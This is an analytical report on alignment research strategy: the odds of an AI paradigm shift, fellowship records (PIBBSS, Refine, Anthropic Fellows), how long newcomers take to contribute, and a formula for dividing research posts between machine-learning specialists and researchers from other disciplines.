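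Byrnes contrasts this with language models, whose power comes almost entirely from imitating human text. That makes them useful quickly, but he thinks it is unclear how to take them far beyond what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one together, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but a language model trained on no grammatical language would not. He expects brain-like AI to build its abilities from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and then to pass the human level with little extra effort.

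If Byrnes is right, DeepMind's argument from incentives gives little reason to expect deep learning to last. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run an AI with human abilities, so the money invested in data centres would hardly matter. A critic expects early versions to need massive amounts of computation, which would restore the established companies' advantage. Byrnes bases his guess on his views about what the brain computes, and nobody has an algorithm to test it on.

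One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely sit undiscovered for years, but points out that people took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases. He also admits that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and that the simulations based on them are toys. The brain therefore shows that another kind of learning algorithm is possible, but gives almost no information about when anyone will work it out.

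Many other researchers doubt that current methods are enough. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel of 24 researchers, which also surveyed 475 others. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, and that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that over 60% saw a role for symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and concepts, in any system approaching human-like reasoning.

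The 76% figure is less useful to the director than it looks, because the question was only about scaling. People who think AI needs continual learning and people who think neural networks are a dead end would both answer "unlikely", but they disagree about which alignment work will last. The result is evidence against the mildest grade of change, but it hardly distinguishes between the other two. The panel also finished its work in the spring of 2025, and academics may have less experience than company researchers of what scaling can do. The answer about symbolic methods is a better sign that researchers expect something new, although a neural network that uses a theorem prover as a tool might satisfy many of them.

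Some prominent sceptics have founded companies based on their views. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when Fortune (2025) quoted his doubts about language models. He left at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop rather than which word comes next. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, left and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns from its own experience through reinforcement learning.

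These companies show that serious researchers and investors think there is a better approach to find. Both still train neural networks, so most of a machine-learning specialist's skills would carry over if either succeeded. Existing alignment results might not, because an AI that learned mainly from its own experience would lack the grounding in human text that makes current models relatively easy to train towards human values. A shift that is modest for engineers can therefore be large for alignment researchers, and the director should care about the effect on alignment research.

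### What 2026 adds

The most obvious evidence for continuity is that current methods have kept working. Even Byrnes has softened his language. In early 2026, he told Doom Debates that he no longer predicts language models will "plateau", because chess engines also keep improving but still can only play chess. He now says that language models will never match the brain in some abilities. He also conceded that the new coding agents could do more than he would have guessed if forced to predict beforehand.

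His revised claim is more careful but also harder to test. In one version, language models struggle more the further they get from anything in their training data. Progress in mathematics is hard to reconcile with this. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, as an example of something people had failed to find despite huge rewards. AI helped prove it in November 2026, which took far more than repeating what is on the internet.

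Byrnes can reply that mathematics, unlike founding a company, has answers a computer can check. Continual learning also remains unsolved, which matters because people get good at most jobs by doing them. Someone in the discussion of the Doom Debates interview suggested having a million copies of a model work for a week and then training its successor on what they learned. Byrnes doubts this would work for long, because he expects the model to learn its mistakes as facts and build further mistakes on them. The person who suggested it could answer that experiments and human reviewers would catch many of the errors.

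This dispute matters more to the director than the one over scaling. If some form of repeated retraining is good enough, the change will be of the middle grade, and people who understand neural networks will be well placed to deal with it. Even Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, leaves open whether such a system could exist, though he argues that its ability to learn would come from the code that gathers data and runs the training rather than from imitating people. One critic of Byrnes has long argued, and still thinks, that language models cannot learn enough without changes to their weights. But he says that relying on this view has made his predictions worse, and he now weakly bets that minor modifications will be enough.

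Developments in 2026 have made it less likely that current methods will stall before AI becomes dangerous, but they have done less to rule out a replacement. Astral Codex Ten suggests that companies tend to adopt a new paradigm when scaling the old one stops producing results, and that they would then spend a few months trying ideas they already had. If so, the success of current methods delays a shift without making it much harder. AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might also help find a better learning algorithm, although Byrnes expects language models to be no more than a useful tool in that search.

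### A separate estimate for each deadline

The director should estimate the chance of a paradigm shift separately for each AI timeline she considers, because the chance depends on how long there is for a shift to happen. She can start with Lindy's law, which bases the chance on the age of the current methods. The table applies it to the transformer and to modern deep learning.

| Deadline | An advance as large as the transformer | An advance as large as deep learning |
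|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 (about 2 years) | 18% | 11% |
| End of 2035 (9 years) | 50% | 36% |
| End of 2045 (19 years) | 68% | 54% |

These figures are based only on AI's age, so she should adjust them for what else is known about AI. They also leave out smaller changes within deep learning. For example, companies are already working on continual learning, which could arrive well before anything as important as the transformer.

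She also needs to adjust the table's figures, because they give the chance of a shift by a certain date, and she wants the chance of a shift *if* that date turns out to be the deadline. Suppose she accepts the 11% chance of a very large advance by early 2029, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a deadline by then if current methods continue. A new method might set developers back while they learned to use it, halving the chance of an early deadline to 15%. Then, if the early deadline did arrive, there would be only about a 6% chance that it had involved a shift (0.11 × 0.15, divided by the sum of that and 0.89 × 0.30). If the new method were instead so powerful that it doubled the chance of an early deadline to 60%, the chance that a shift was involved would be about 20%.

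The lower figure is the usual reason for assuming that today's methods will still be in use if the deadline comes early. Forethought makes the same assumption when it says that on short timelines superintelligence is especially likely to come from the current paradigm. This also fits Byrnes's 2025 forecast that brain-like AI would probably take five to 25 years, though he didn't claim to know. Someone who finds him convincing should raise their probability of a shift by 2029, but also move much of their probability for the deadline itself into the 2030s and 2040s.

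The main reason to doubt the lower figure is that AI may speed up the research. A shift depends on how much is discovered, which calendar years measure only roughly. If AI let researchers do ten years' work in the next two, the rule of thumb would put the chance of an advance as large as deep learning at 38% instead of 11%, and there might be time for several smaller ones. Such a speedup is most likely in the scenarios where the deadline is early. The director therefore needs two estimates for 2029, one where people still do most of the research and one where AI does, weighted by how likely each is to lead to a deadline by then.

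She could reasonably estimate a low chance, perhaps 5–20%, that AI will have a fundamentally new basis by early 2029, and a much higher chance by 2035. The chance of changes within deep learning large enough to invalidate some alignment results should be substantial even by early 2029. These estimates are judgements, and someone who had studied the brain or worked at a leading AI company might defend quite different ones.

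### From a likely shift to a hiring decision

Even if the director concludes that a shift is likely, that may not justify hiring from other disciplines. In 2022 a group of machine-learning safety researchers pointed out that researchers don't get to choose which paradigm wins. If the current one is flawed, its replacement may still have nothing to do with the approach they would prefer.

Their example is computer vision. In the 1980s many of the field's best people treated it as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probabilistic models and control theory. They kept at it for years, but computers learned to recognise objects only when researchers trained neural networks on large collections of images. Much of the earlier work turned out to be unnecessary. A funder who had correctly predicted a revolution in computer vision and hired geometers to prepare for it would have gained very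 little.

The objection is strong because this kind of hedge works only if the paradigm shifts and the discipline she picks is the one that matters afterwards. If the chance of a shift is 30% and the chance that she picks the right discipline is one in five, the hedge works 6% of the time. The same researchers note that when a new method replaces the old ones in a field, algorithms and techniques rarely survive, but datasets, research communities and a culture of taking safety seriously often do. They would rather hedge by getting more machine-learning researchers to care about safety, since those people will be around to work on whatever comes next.

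Some disciplines are useful whichever paradigm prevails. People will have to judge the work of any future AI, often with less information than the AI has. Economists study how to get honest work from someone better informed than you are, complexity theorists study when a weak checker can verify the claims of a much stronger system, and cognitive scientists study the mistakes people make when they judge evidence. All this could help with language models now and with a quite different kind of AI in 2040. The director doesn't have to predict which paradigm will prevail to hire such people, and they become more valuable relative to specialists in the inner workings of transformers if a shift is likely.

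However, a theory of oversight may depend on assumptions that don't hold for the next kind of AI, for instance that an AI can't change its goals while people are checking its work. And if superintelligence arrived as suddenly as Byrnes expects, there might be no period when human judgement was much use.

The answer also doesn't cover a discipline that matters only if a particular successor replaces deep learning. Neuroscience is the clearest example. Brains are available to study now, and Byrnes is trying to work out how their reward system produces kindness and other social instincts, hoping to build something similar into AI. Neuroscience is a better bet than a discipline picked at random, because the brain is the one general intelligence known to work. But the director should hire for it only if she finds his view of the next paradigm plausible. The work may not require a career neuroscientist.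 Byrnes trained as a physicist, and by early 2026 he had turned from the neuroscience to relating what he had learned to reinforcement learning.

Computer vision also shows the risk of hiring only specialists in the leading method. The neural-network researchers who eventually succeeded had spent much of their careers outside the mainstream, and a funder who backed only the dominant approach would have missed them. But they were still AI researchers, so their success supports hiring people who use different methods more than hiring people from other disciplines. If the director mainly expects changes within deep learning, her best hedge may be a machine-learning specialist who has already had to abandon one set of methods and learn another.

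## How long newcomers take to contribute and what carries over

A researcher from any discipline can help only if they produce something useful before the deadline. Lead time, the time from recruiting a researcher to their first useful contribution, has four parts: finding a mentor, learning the alignment problem, learning the tools, and producing a first result. The director should estimate each part separately, because outside researchers are slower than machine-learning specialists at only some of them.

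Finding a mentor seems to take machine-learning researchers and researchers from other disciplines about as long. MATS, a fellowship through which many machine-learning researchers enter alignment, closed applications for its autumn 2026 round on June 7 and ran the programme from September 28 to December 4. Applicants waited almost four months after the deadline to start and finished six months after it. PIBBSS (2026) closed applications for its current fellowship for outside researchers on July 20. That fellowship starts in November and ends in February, about seven months after the deadline. A director who already has willing mentors could skip much of the wait. The two groups differ more in how much they have to learn and how often they have work to show at the end.

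### What the PIBBSS cohorts produced

PIBBSS, which Nora Ammann co-founded, has published the most detailed record of outside researchers entering alignment. Its first fellowship, in the summer of 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors and lasted 12 weeks. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. Many knew little or nothing about alignment, so the organisers ran a six-week reading group beforehand.

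Afterwards, PIBBSS judged that six to ten of the 20 had made interesting progress, but that too little of it had been written up for others to read. Some fellows were aiming for academic papers, which take longer than forum posts. Fellows learned the problem better than the organisers had expected, but had more trouble than expected learning the tools. Those who wanted to apply, for example, evolutionary biology to the training of current AI systems needed more machine learning than the programme taught them. Fellows with little research experience also struggled more.

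The figure of six to ten is the organisers' opinion of their own programme, and they were seeking money to run it again. When asked about this, PIBBSS said that partial outputs made it hard to evaluate the projects in detail.

The 2023 fellowship had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. According to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* (2024), the fellows had about three more years of research experience on average, and most had a doctorate or were finishing one. The organisers also asked for three written reports during the summer, brought everyone to Prague for six weeks, and held a public symposium at the end. They were much more excited about the results, which included new theorems in decision theory and a law professor's paper on making AI companies liable for catastrophic risks. Some fellows went on to join AI safety organisations or other fellowships, or to teach AI safety at universities, but the retrospective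 gives no numbers.

The programme had more experienced fellows and became better organised in the same year, so nobody can say which change helped more. The director can copy both by hiring people who have already finished research projects and asking them for written work early.

In 2024 PIBBSS listed 12 projects and reported more publication-ready work, with more of it on present-day AI. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and found that the features tend to occur together in patterns. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked on a theory of how networks learn. Another fellow received a postdoctoral offer through the programme. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least seven out of ten, and one placed a paper at the 70th percentile of research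 on the inner mechanisms of models. That is respectable for a summer's work, but a funder who wants ideas that specialists would never have had is hoping for more than a fairly good paper in an existing field.

There is less public information about the two latest years. By mid-2026 PIBBSS had more than 73 alumni, and it names Anthropic, UK AISI, Oxford, Harvard and Google among the places they have gone. It doesn't say how many went to each place or how many left the field, so the director can't use the list to estimate how likely a newcomer is to stay.

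### Ammann's diagnosis

After stepping down as leader in 2024, Ammann wrote that she hadn't been entirely happy with the concrete research outputs of the first two years, though the retrospectives might suggest otherwise. She remained strongly in favour of theory, but she had seen many intriguing theoretical ideas come to nothing because nobody turned them into claims about a real system that an experiment could test. Without experiments, she argued, theorists struggle to know what to work on next or whether they are making progress.

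One of Ammann's remedies was to include some people who do experimental machine learning. She wanted them to make up roughly 10–15% of the cohort, or two or three people in 20, partly because she thought they improved everyone else's work. Above 20%, she would start to worry that the programme was losing what made it different. She was designing one programme for outsiders in a field that already had others for machine-learning researchers, so her figures aren't a recommended mix for alignment as a whole.

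Some people thought PIBBSS was overcorrecting. One critic thought that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon had not depended much on quick feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Its research director replied that it would have, and suspected that Carnot and Shannon had benefited from the industrial advances around them. Even if the critic is right about the history, a theorist who needs decades to be proved right is a poor hire if the deadline is 2029.

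Outside researchers can contribute sooner if they share the experimental work with an engineer. In a funding appeal, PIBBSS says that pairing senior theorists with experienced machine-learning engineers significantly improved the experimental side of its best-known project. A director can do the same, but it takes up a specialist's time.

### Computational mechanics, from idea to result

That project applied computational mechanics to language models. The theory, which the physicist James Crutchfield and others developed, concerns what an observer must track to predict a sequence as well as possible. Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1 should think there is a two-in-three chance that it was the fixed 1 and a one-in-three chance that it was the random digit. If another 1 follows, they know exactly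 where they are in the cycle, because a 0 always follows the random digit, so the first 1 must have been the fixed one.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, 2024) tested whether a transformer keeps track of beliefs like these. The training data came from a source with three hidden states, so an observer's beliefs about the current state consist of three probabilities that add up to one. Each set of beliefs can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the theory predicted that the points for this source would form a fractal. Adam Shai and his collaborators trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, then used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its internal activity, and found the fractal. When they shuffled which beliefs belonged to which inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was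 not just a product of the method.

The project's history can be pieced together from an AXRP interview, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), and Shai's New Year note, *Some personal reflections on the last year, and some thoughts for next*. The earlier dates are approximate.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2014–2016 | Shai, a neuroscientist, reads about the theory. He later tries several times to apply it to brain data and fails |
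| Late 2022 | ChatGPT appears. Around this time Shai discusses the theory with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher |
| Autumn 2023 | Shai starts working with Paul Riechers, a physicist who did his doctorate in Crutchfield's group |
| Around January 2024 | Shai leaves neuroscience for AI safety. Riechers joins MATS |
| April 2024 | They publish the first result |
| December 2024 | They present the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference |

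Shai published the result on April 16, about four months after leaving neuroscience. That was perhaps half a year after he and Riechers began working together, a year and a half after the conversations with Gietelink Oldenziel began, and eight to ten years after he first read about the theory. How long the director would have waited depends on when she would have found him. If she had hired him in January 2024, she would have waited four months, but only because he already had an idea, a collaborator who knew the mathematics and some months of preparation. Ammann notes that the idea was relatively mature when PIBBSS took it on. Funding a neuroscientist in 2016 in the hope of something similar would have meant a much longer wait.

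Shai succeeded with a theory from physics that he had never managed to use in neuroscience, the discipline on his CV. He told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that ChatGPT had made his intuitions about how intelligence works seem completely wrong. A director hiring by discipline might have hired him for the wrong reason when looking for neuroscientists, or missed him when looking for physicists.

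Getting from a first result to anything that might help with alignment also took much longer. In July 2025 Simplex (2025), the organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, described three further papers, still mostly about toy models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) then looked for similar structures in the language model Gemma-2-9B. Of 13 promising groups of features, five passed a test of whether the predicted geometry was informative. An attempt to steer the model supported the same conclusion for only one group. Two years after the fractal result, the evidence was still preliminary, and a method for making language models safer was further off.

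People remember this case because it worked. The same is true of Timaeus, a group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how networks develop during training. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* presents it as one of the funder's early successes. Timaeus started with $143,000 in August 2023, later merged with another organisation, and won a $160 million grant. The grant shows that a funder was convinced, but it doesn't show how many similar projects failed.

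### Refine

In 2022 the AI company Conjecture tried a more ambitious program, an incubator called Refine that was supposed to turn newcomers into independent alignment researchers with original ideas in three months. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* describes two weeks of study, mainly of the history and philosophy of science and of how alignment researchers know what they know, followed by ten weeks of proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing.

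Adam Shimi, who ran Conjecture's Refine program, concluded in *What I Learned Running Refine* that he had not done enough to reach people from varied backgrounds. He said that even PIBBSS, which had done better, had trouble reaching people in the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and cope with working alone. Most of the participants did well on these traits overall, but each had at least one to improve. Conjecture planned no more cohorts after the first.

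Someone who had discussed the programme with Shimi thought he was judging it too harshly, since even a very good programme would mostly produce variations on existing approaches, but agreed that three months was clearly too short. Commenting on PIBBSS's funding appeal, Ryan Kidd of MATS said it would ideally take 12–24 months to train what he calls connectors, people who link exploratory theory to experiments. Other programmes have also found that projects need more time. Pivotal Research, another AI safety fellowship, offers extensions of up to six months and accepted about 90% of extension requests in its last cohort. PIBBSS, now called PrincInt, has added two-year postdoctoral posts for mathematicians at the Fields Institute in Toronto.

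### Comparison with machine-learning specialists

The nearest comparison is Anthropic's fellowship for engineers and researchers. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and over 65% have published work from it. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, the programme lasts four months, and over 40% of the first cohort were hired. At PIBBSS in 2022, by contrast, 30–50% of fellows made progress that the organisers considered interesting, and fewer had anything to publish by the end of the summer.

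The gap fits the simple argument, but discipline may explain only part of it. Anthropic's fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing and work on questions its researchers have already chosen. PIBBSS fellows often had to work out first what their field could contribute. A physicist might publish just as often with Anthropic's mentors and computing budget, and an engineer might have little to show if asked to invent a new research direction in 12 weeks. Some of Anthropic's fellows may also not be machine-learning specialists.

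Neither programme has a comparison group, so we can't tell from their results whether they train people well or pick people who would have succeeded anyway. Measuring what a fellowship adds would require following similar applicants who were turned away, or admitting borderline applicants at random. PIBBSS cohorts are also so small that two more successful projects would raise the programme's success rate by ten percentage points.

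### Estimating lead time

The director still needs estimates, and these records are better than no evidence. The table uses them to estimate roughly how many months newcomers take to contribute, counting only those who do produce something. It separates outside researchers who can use their own field's methods, such as proofs or experiments on human judgement, from those who must learn to experiment on neural networks.

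| Part of lead time | Machine-learning specialist | Outsider using own methods | Outsider learning to run experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a mentor | 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Learning the problem | 0–1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Learning the tools | 0–1 | 0–1 | 3–6 |
| Producing a first result | 3–6 | 3–12 | 3–12 |
| Total | 6–13 | 7–20 | 10–25 |

The first row comes from the fellowships' calendars and the second from the PIBBSS reading group. The third is mostly a guess, based on how long Riechers spent learning about transformers with Shai and then at MATS. AI coding tools may already have made that estimate too high. The last part varies most. A project on how artificial agents learn social norms began in the 2023 fellowship and reached a conference in 2024. One on lifelong learning began in 2022 and also appeared in 2024, which is longer than the time given in the table.

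Later projects can be much quicker. Guillaume Corlouer, a 2023 fellow, and a co-author began and finished a study of lying in language models within a few months in 2024. This is only one example, but it suggests that newcomers need much of the lead time only for their first project.

The extra time newcomers need matters far more if the deadline is near. Suppose the director starts recruiting now, and each person's delay falls in the middle of their range. By the end of January 2029, 26 months away, the specialist will have done about 16 months of useful work, the outsider with their own methods about 12, and the outsider who had to learn to run experiments about eight, half as much as the specialist. If the deadline is the end of 2035, the specialist will have done only about 9% more than the outsider who had to learn to run experiments.

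She also has to allow for people who never produce anything useful. Based on these records, she might give a specialist a 50–75% chance of a useful result within two years, and an outside researcher 30–50%. Both ranges are deliberately cautious because published papers and interesting progress aren't always useful for alignment. She would learn more about a particular candidate from a one- or two-month paid trial project than from any of these averages.

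### Estimating carry-over

Carry-over is the share of a researcher's skill or results that stays useful when the deadline or the paradigm differs from what the director expected. Outside researchers also arrive with some knowledge that isn't useful in alignment, even if the director's expectations prove correct. One fellow in 2023 reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience don't transfer one-to-one to neural networks, and that some may not turn into anything useful.

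It is hard to estimate how much research would remain useful after a change of paradigm, and computational mechanics is an example. Riechers told AXRP that most of its results aren't about neural networks, so the theory should remain applicable as designs change. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They found much the same geometry in transformers and in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. But Simplex's later work on how transformers use attention to build that geometry would be less useful if another design replaced transformers.

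But both kinds of network had learned by predicting the next symbol. AXRP's host pointed out that AI systems also act on the world and change it, and Riechers replied that the theory's treatment of agents was still preliminary. Simplex also expects a network's design to matter more in situations unlike its training data, which is where alignment researchers most fear that a model will misbehave. So these researchers may most need a part of the theory that carries over less easily.

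With those reservations, the director might begin with the following guesses for skills and results taken together.

| Change in AI | Machine-learning specialist | Outsider using own methods | Outsider who learned to run experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods within deep learning | 50–80% | 60–90% | 50–80% |
| A fundamentally new basis | 10–30% | 20–70% | 20–40% |

If a fundamentally new kind of AI replaces deep learning, how much carries over will vary most among outsiders who use their own field's methods. An economist's theory of oversight might still apply almost unchanged, while a physicist's theory of how neural networks train might not apply at all. Outsiders who have learned to experiment on neural networks risk losing about as much of their expertise as specialists do, but they can fall back on their original field.

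If the deadline comes later than expected, a specialist hired for 2029 can keep working, and someone halfway through learning the field has time to finish. If it comes a year early, the person still learning may have contributed nothing. The director can reduce that risk by asking newcomers to write up something usable within their first six months, even if it is only a clear account of why a method from their field doesn't work.

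## Calculating how to divide posts between disciplines

The director now has rough estimates of when the deadline will come, how likely a paradigm shift is by then, and how long newcomers take to become useful. She can combine them into one number for each kind of hire. Toby Ord does a simple version of this calculation in his Forethought essay. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, from planning it to waiting for people to read it, and that there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving in that time. A new book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it were sure to be in time. Ord used to think there was no time for another book, and now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

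### A formula for one hire

Unlike a book, a researcher goes on producing. Someone who needs a year to get started has two useful years before a deadline three years away, and 18 before one 19 years away. So the value of a hire is a sum over possible deadlines. For each deadline, the director multiplies its probability, the leverage of a year's work, the years left after the hire's lead time, and the hire's average yearly output. In symbols:

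*V* = Σ *P*(*d*) × *L*(*d*) × (*d* − *t*) × [(1 − *s*(*d*)) × *y*₁ + *s*(*d*) × *y*₂]

Here *d* is the number of years until the deadline, *P*(*d*) is the probability that the deadline comes at *d*, *L*(*d*) is the leverage and *t* is the lead time. *s*(*d*) is the chance that the paradigm will have shifted if the deadline comes at *d*, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the hire's yearly output under a stable and a shifted paradigm. If the lead time is longer than *d*, the hire contributes nothing. Output means work that applies to the AI in use at the deadline, so a shift also reduces the value of earlier work.

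Here is an example with invented numbers. A specialist has a lead time of one year and a yearly output of 1 if the paradigm is stable or 0.4 if it shifts. An outside researcher has a lead time of three years and a yearly output of 0.5 if the paradigm is stable or 0.8 if it shifts. For now, the example assumes that every year of work has the same leverage.

| Deadline | Probability | Chance of a shift | Specialist (years × output) | Outside researcher (years × output) |
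|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30% | 10% | 2 × 0.94 = 1.88 | 0 × 0.53 = 0 |
| 9 years | 40% | 40% | 8 × 0.76 = 6.08 | 6 × 0.62 = 3.72 |
| 19 years | 30% | 70% | 18 × 0.58 = 10.44 | 16 × 0.71 = 11.36 |
| Weighted total | | | 6.13 | 4.90 |

The specialist is worth 25% more. The two later deadlines account for most of both totals because they leave more years to work in. A director who thinks early work matters more can correct for this with the leverage term. If a year of work has a leverage of 1 for the three-year deadline, 0.5 for the nine-year one and 0.2 for the 19-year one, the totals fall to 2.41 and 1.43, and the specialist's advantage rises to 69%.

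She can also work out how likely a shift would have to be for the two to be equal. With a three-year deadline, no probability is high enough, because the outside researcher has only just finished learning when the deadline arrives. The required probability is about 76% with a nine-year deadline and about 64% with a 19-year deadline. In the example, the chance of a shift is high enough only with the 19-year deadline, where the outside researcher comes out ahead by just 9%.

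On these numbers, the average outside researcher rarely beats the average specialist, even though the example assumes that a shift is quite likely in the long run. But the director is choosing between individual candidates. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, and guesses that a best option needing five to ten years to produce results would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Candidates for a post probably differ by similar amounts, so a gap of 25% or even 69% between the group averages is a poor reason to turn down an economist who looks three times as promising as the next specialist on the list.

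If the candidates all look about equally good for their group, though, the formula gives ten specialists, so the case for a mixed group has to rest on something the formula leaves out.

### Diminishing returns

The calculation ignores the fact that the tenth specialist is usually less useful than the first. Ten people trained in the same methods tend to have overlapping ideas, so the tenth may spend a year on something one of the others would have got to anyway.

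If each group's total value grows with the square root of its size, so that four people achieve twice as much as one, the best division of posts is proportional to the squares of the individual values. Without leverage weights, the ratio is 6.13² to 4.90², or about 6 to 4. With them, it is 2.41² to 1.43², or about 7 to 3.

Without the weights, ten specialists would produce a total value of 19.4, while six specialists and four outside researchers would produce 24.8, or 28% more. The exact split hardly matters, since five of each, or seven specialists and three outside researchers, would do almost as well. Even nine specialists and one outside researcher would produce 23.3, so the first outside post provides more than 70% of the available gain.

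This result is less impressive than it looks, because a square-root curve is infinitely steep at zero. The best split therefore always includes at least a fraction of a person from every group, however unpromising. Anyone who chooses this curve has already decided in favour of some diversity, and the calculation only determines how much to have.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) uses a curve under which it can be best either to divide workers between two methods or to put them all on one. Kitcher imagined chemists with two methods for finding a molecule's structure, X-ray crystallography and building models by guesswork. They all agree that crystallography is more likely to work, so they all use it, and they never find the structure. Kitcher set the chance that a method succeeds with *n* workers at *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance with unlimited workers and *k*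 is how quickly extra workers help. To keep the algebra simple, he assumed that the two methods can't both succeed. With *N* workers in total, the best number to put on the better method is (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / (2*k*). Dividing the workers is best whenever ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is smaller than *kN*.

The director can put her own values in place of *p*₁ and *p*₂, since only their ratio matters. If *k* is 0.1, ten people achieve 63% of what a group could ever achieve, and the formula gives six specialists and four outside researchers, or eight and two with leverage weights. If *k* is 0.02, ten people achieve only 18%, and all ten posts should go to specialists. So a modest advantage for specialists is enough to rule out hiring outside researchers if ten specialists would achieve only a small share of what specialists could ever achieve.

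Kitcher also considered approaches that achieve little until enough people work on them. On his second curve, an approach that needs five people to reach its full potential achieves about 10% of it with one person and about 65% with three. If each of two approaches needs the whole workforce or more, everyone should work on the more promising one. If each needs less than half, the workforce should split, because both can then reach their full potential. If alignment research is like this, hiring one economist alongside nine engineers would waste a post, and hiring three economists would be better than hiring an economist, a biologist and a physicist.

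The answer also depends on how the director groups the disciplines. If she treats economics, physics, neuroscience, mathematics and cognitive science as five groups, each with its own square-root curve, the rule gives about two posts to machine-learning specialists and eight to everyone else. If she also divides machine learning into five specialisms, which she could just as well do, the split returns to 6 to 4. She can't tell from the calculation which grouping is right. Returns diminish when people duplicate each other's work, and duplication depends much more on their approaches than on their degrees.

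### Which assumptions change the answer

The next table changes the example one assumption at a time. The last two columns show how many of the ten posts would go to specialists under the square-root rule.

| Change to the example | Specialist's value | Outside researcher's value | Specialists, equal leverage | Specialists, leverage weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.13 | 4.90 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
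| Earlier deadlines (50%, 30%, 20%) | 4.85 | 3.39 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Later deadlines (10%, 30%, 60%) | 8.28 | 7.93 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Shifts more likely (20%, 60%, 90%) | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| No chance of a shift | 9.20 | 3.60 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Outside researchers need 1.5 years, not 3 | 6.13 | 5.83 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Outside researchers produce 0.5 even after a shift | 6.13 | 3.60 | 7.4 | 8.3 |

Timelines make only a moderate difference here, although people who disagree about staffing often argue about them. Raising the chance of a three-year deadline from 10% to 50% gives specialists one or two more posts. Timelines alone would make the average outside researcher more valuable than the average specialist only if the director gave the 19-year deadline a probability of roughly 70% or more. Her view of the paradigm can matter more, although few people would defend the extreme belief that there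 is no chance of a shift.

Two of the invented numbers look too high. The first is the lead time of three years, because, judging by the fellowship records, newcomers who produce anything usually do so within about two. The second is the output of 0.8 after a shift, which implies that outside researchers become more productive when the paradigm changes. That is plausible only if the director happens to have picked disciplines that matter more afterwards. For a theory that applies equally well to any kind of AI, an output that stays at 0.5 is a more natural guess. Correcting both numbers gives the outside researcher a value of 4.35 and the specialists 6.7 posts, or 7.2 with leverage weights. This split is close to the original one only because the two corrections happen to work in opposite directions.

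### Approaches that fail together

Diminishing returns concern how much each extra person adds to an approach that works. The director also has to consider that her main approach may fail.

If one working approach is enough, a second approach helps only to the extent that it can succeed where the first fails. Suppose the first has a 50% chance of working, and the second works in 80% of the cases where the first works and 10% of the cases where it fails. The second then has a 45% chance overall, but adding it raises the chance that at least one works from 50% to just 55%. Adding instead an approach that has a 20% chance of working, whether or not the first does, would raise it to 60%.

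Alignment researchers have made this argument for years. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) reasoned that because nobody knows how future AI will be designed, different teams should work under different assumptions. Some of their work might be useless, but the chance that at least one team was right would be higher.

In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, a memo for discussion, Ryan Kidd of MATS later gave several reasons for running more lines of research at once, and wrote that the field should pursue agendas with "decorrelated failure modes" (Kidd, 2023). The first reason on his list is short timelines. If existing teams have too little time to work through their ideas one after another, other teams have to try other ideas at the same time. The simple argument that a near deadline favours concentrating on what specialists already do misses this reason to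 spread out. Both can be right if the people who start the extra lines of research are ready to begin now.

The memo also suggests that such people are scarce. Kidd thought the main shortage was of research leads, who have their own account of what could go wrong and how their work would help, and who can revise it when a new paradigm appears. Engineers and other contributors are easier to train or hire. An outside researcher who joins an existing agenda as one more contributor therefore does little to make the director's bets less correlated. That researcher might make them much less correlated by leading a new agenda, with a machine-learning engineer to run the experiments.

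The memo doesn't discuss disciplines, though, and claiming that people from different disciplines fail independently is a further step. There is some evidence on how often different *approaches* share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) begins with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently and a disaster happens only when all ten fail, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same conditions, the probability is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

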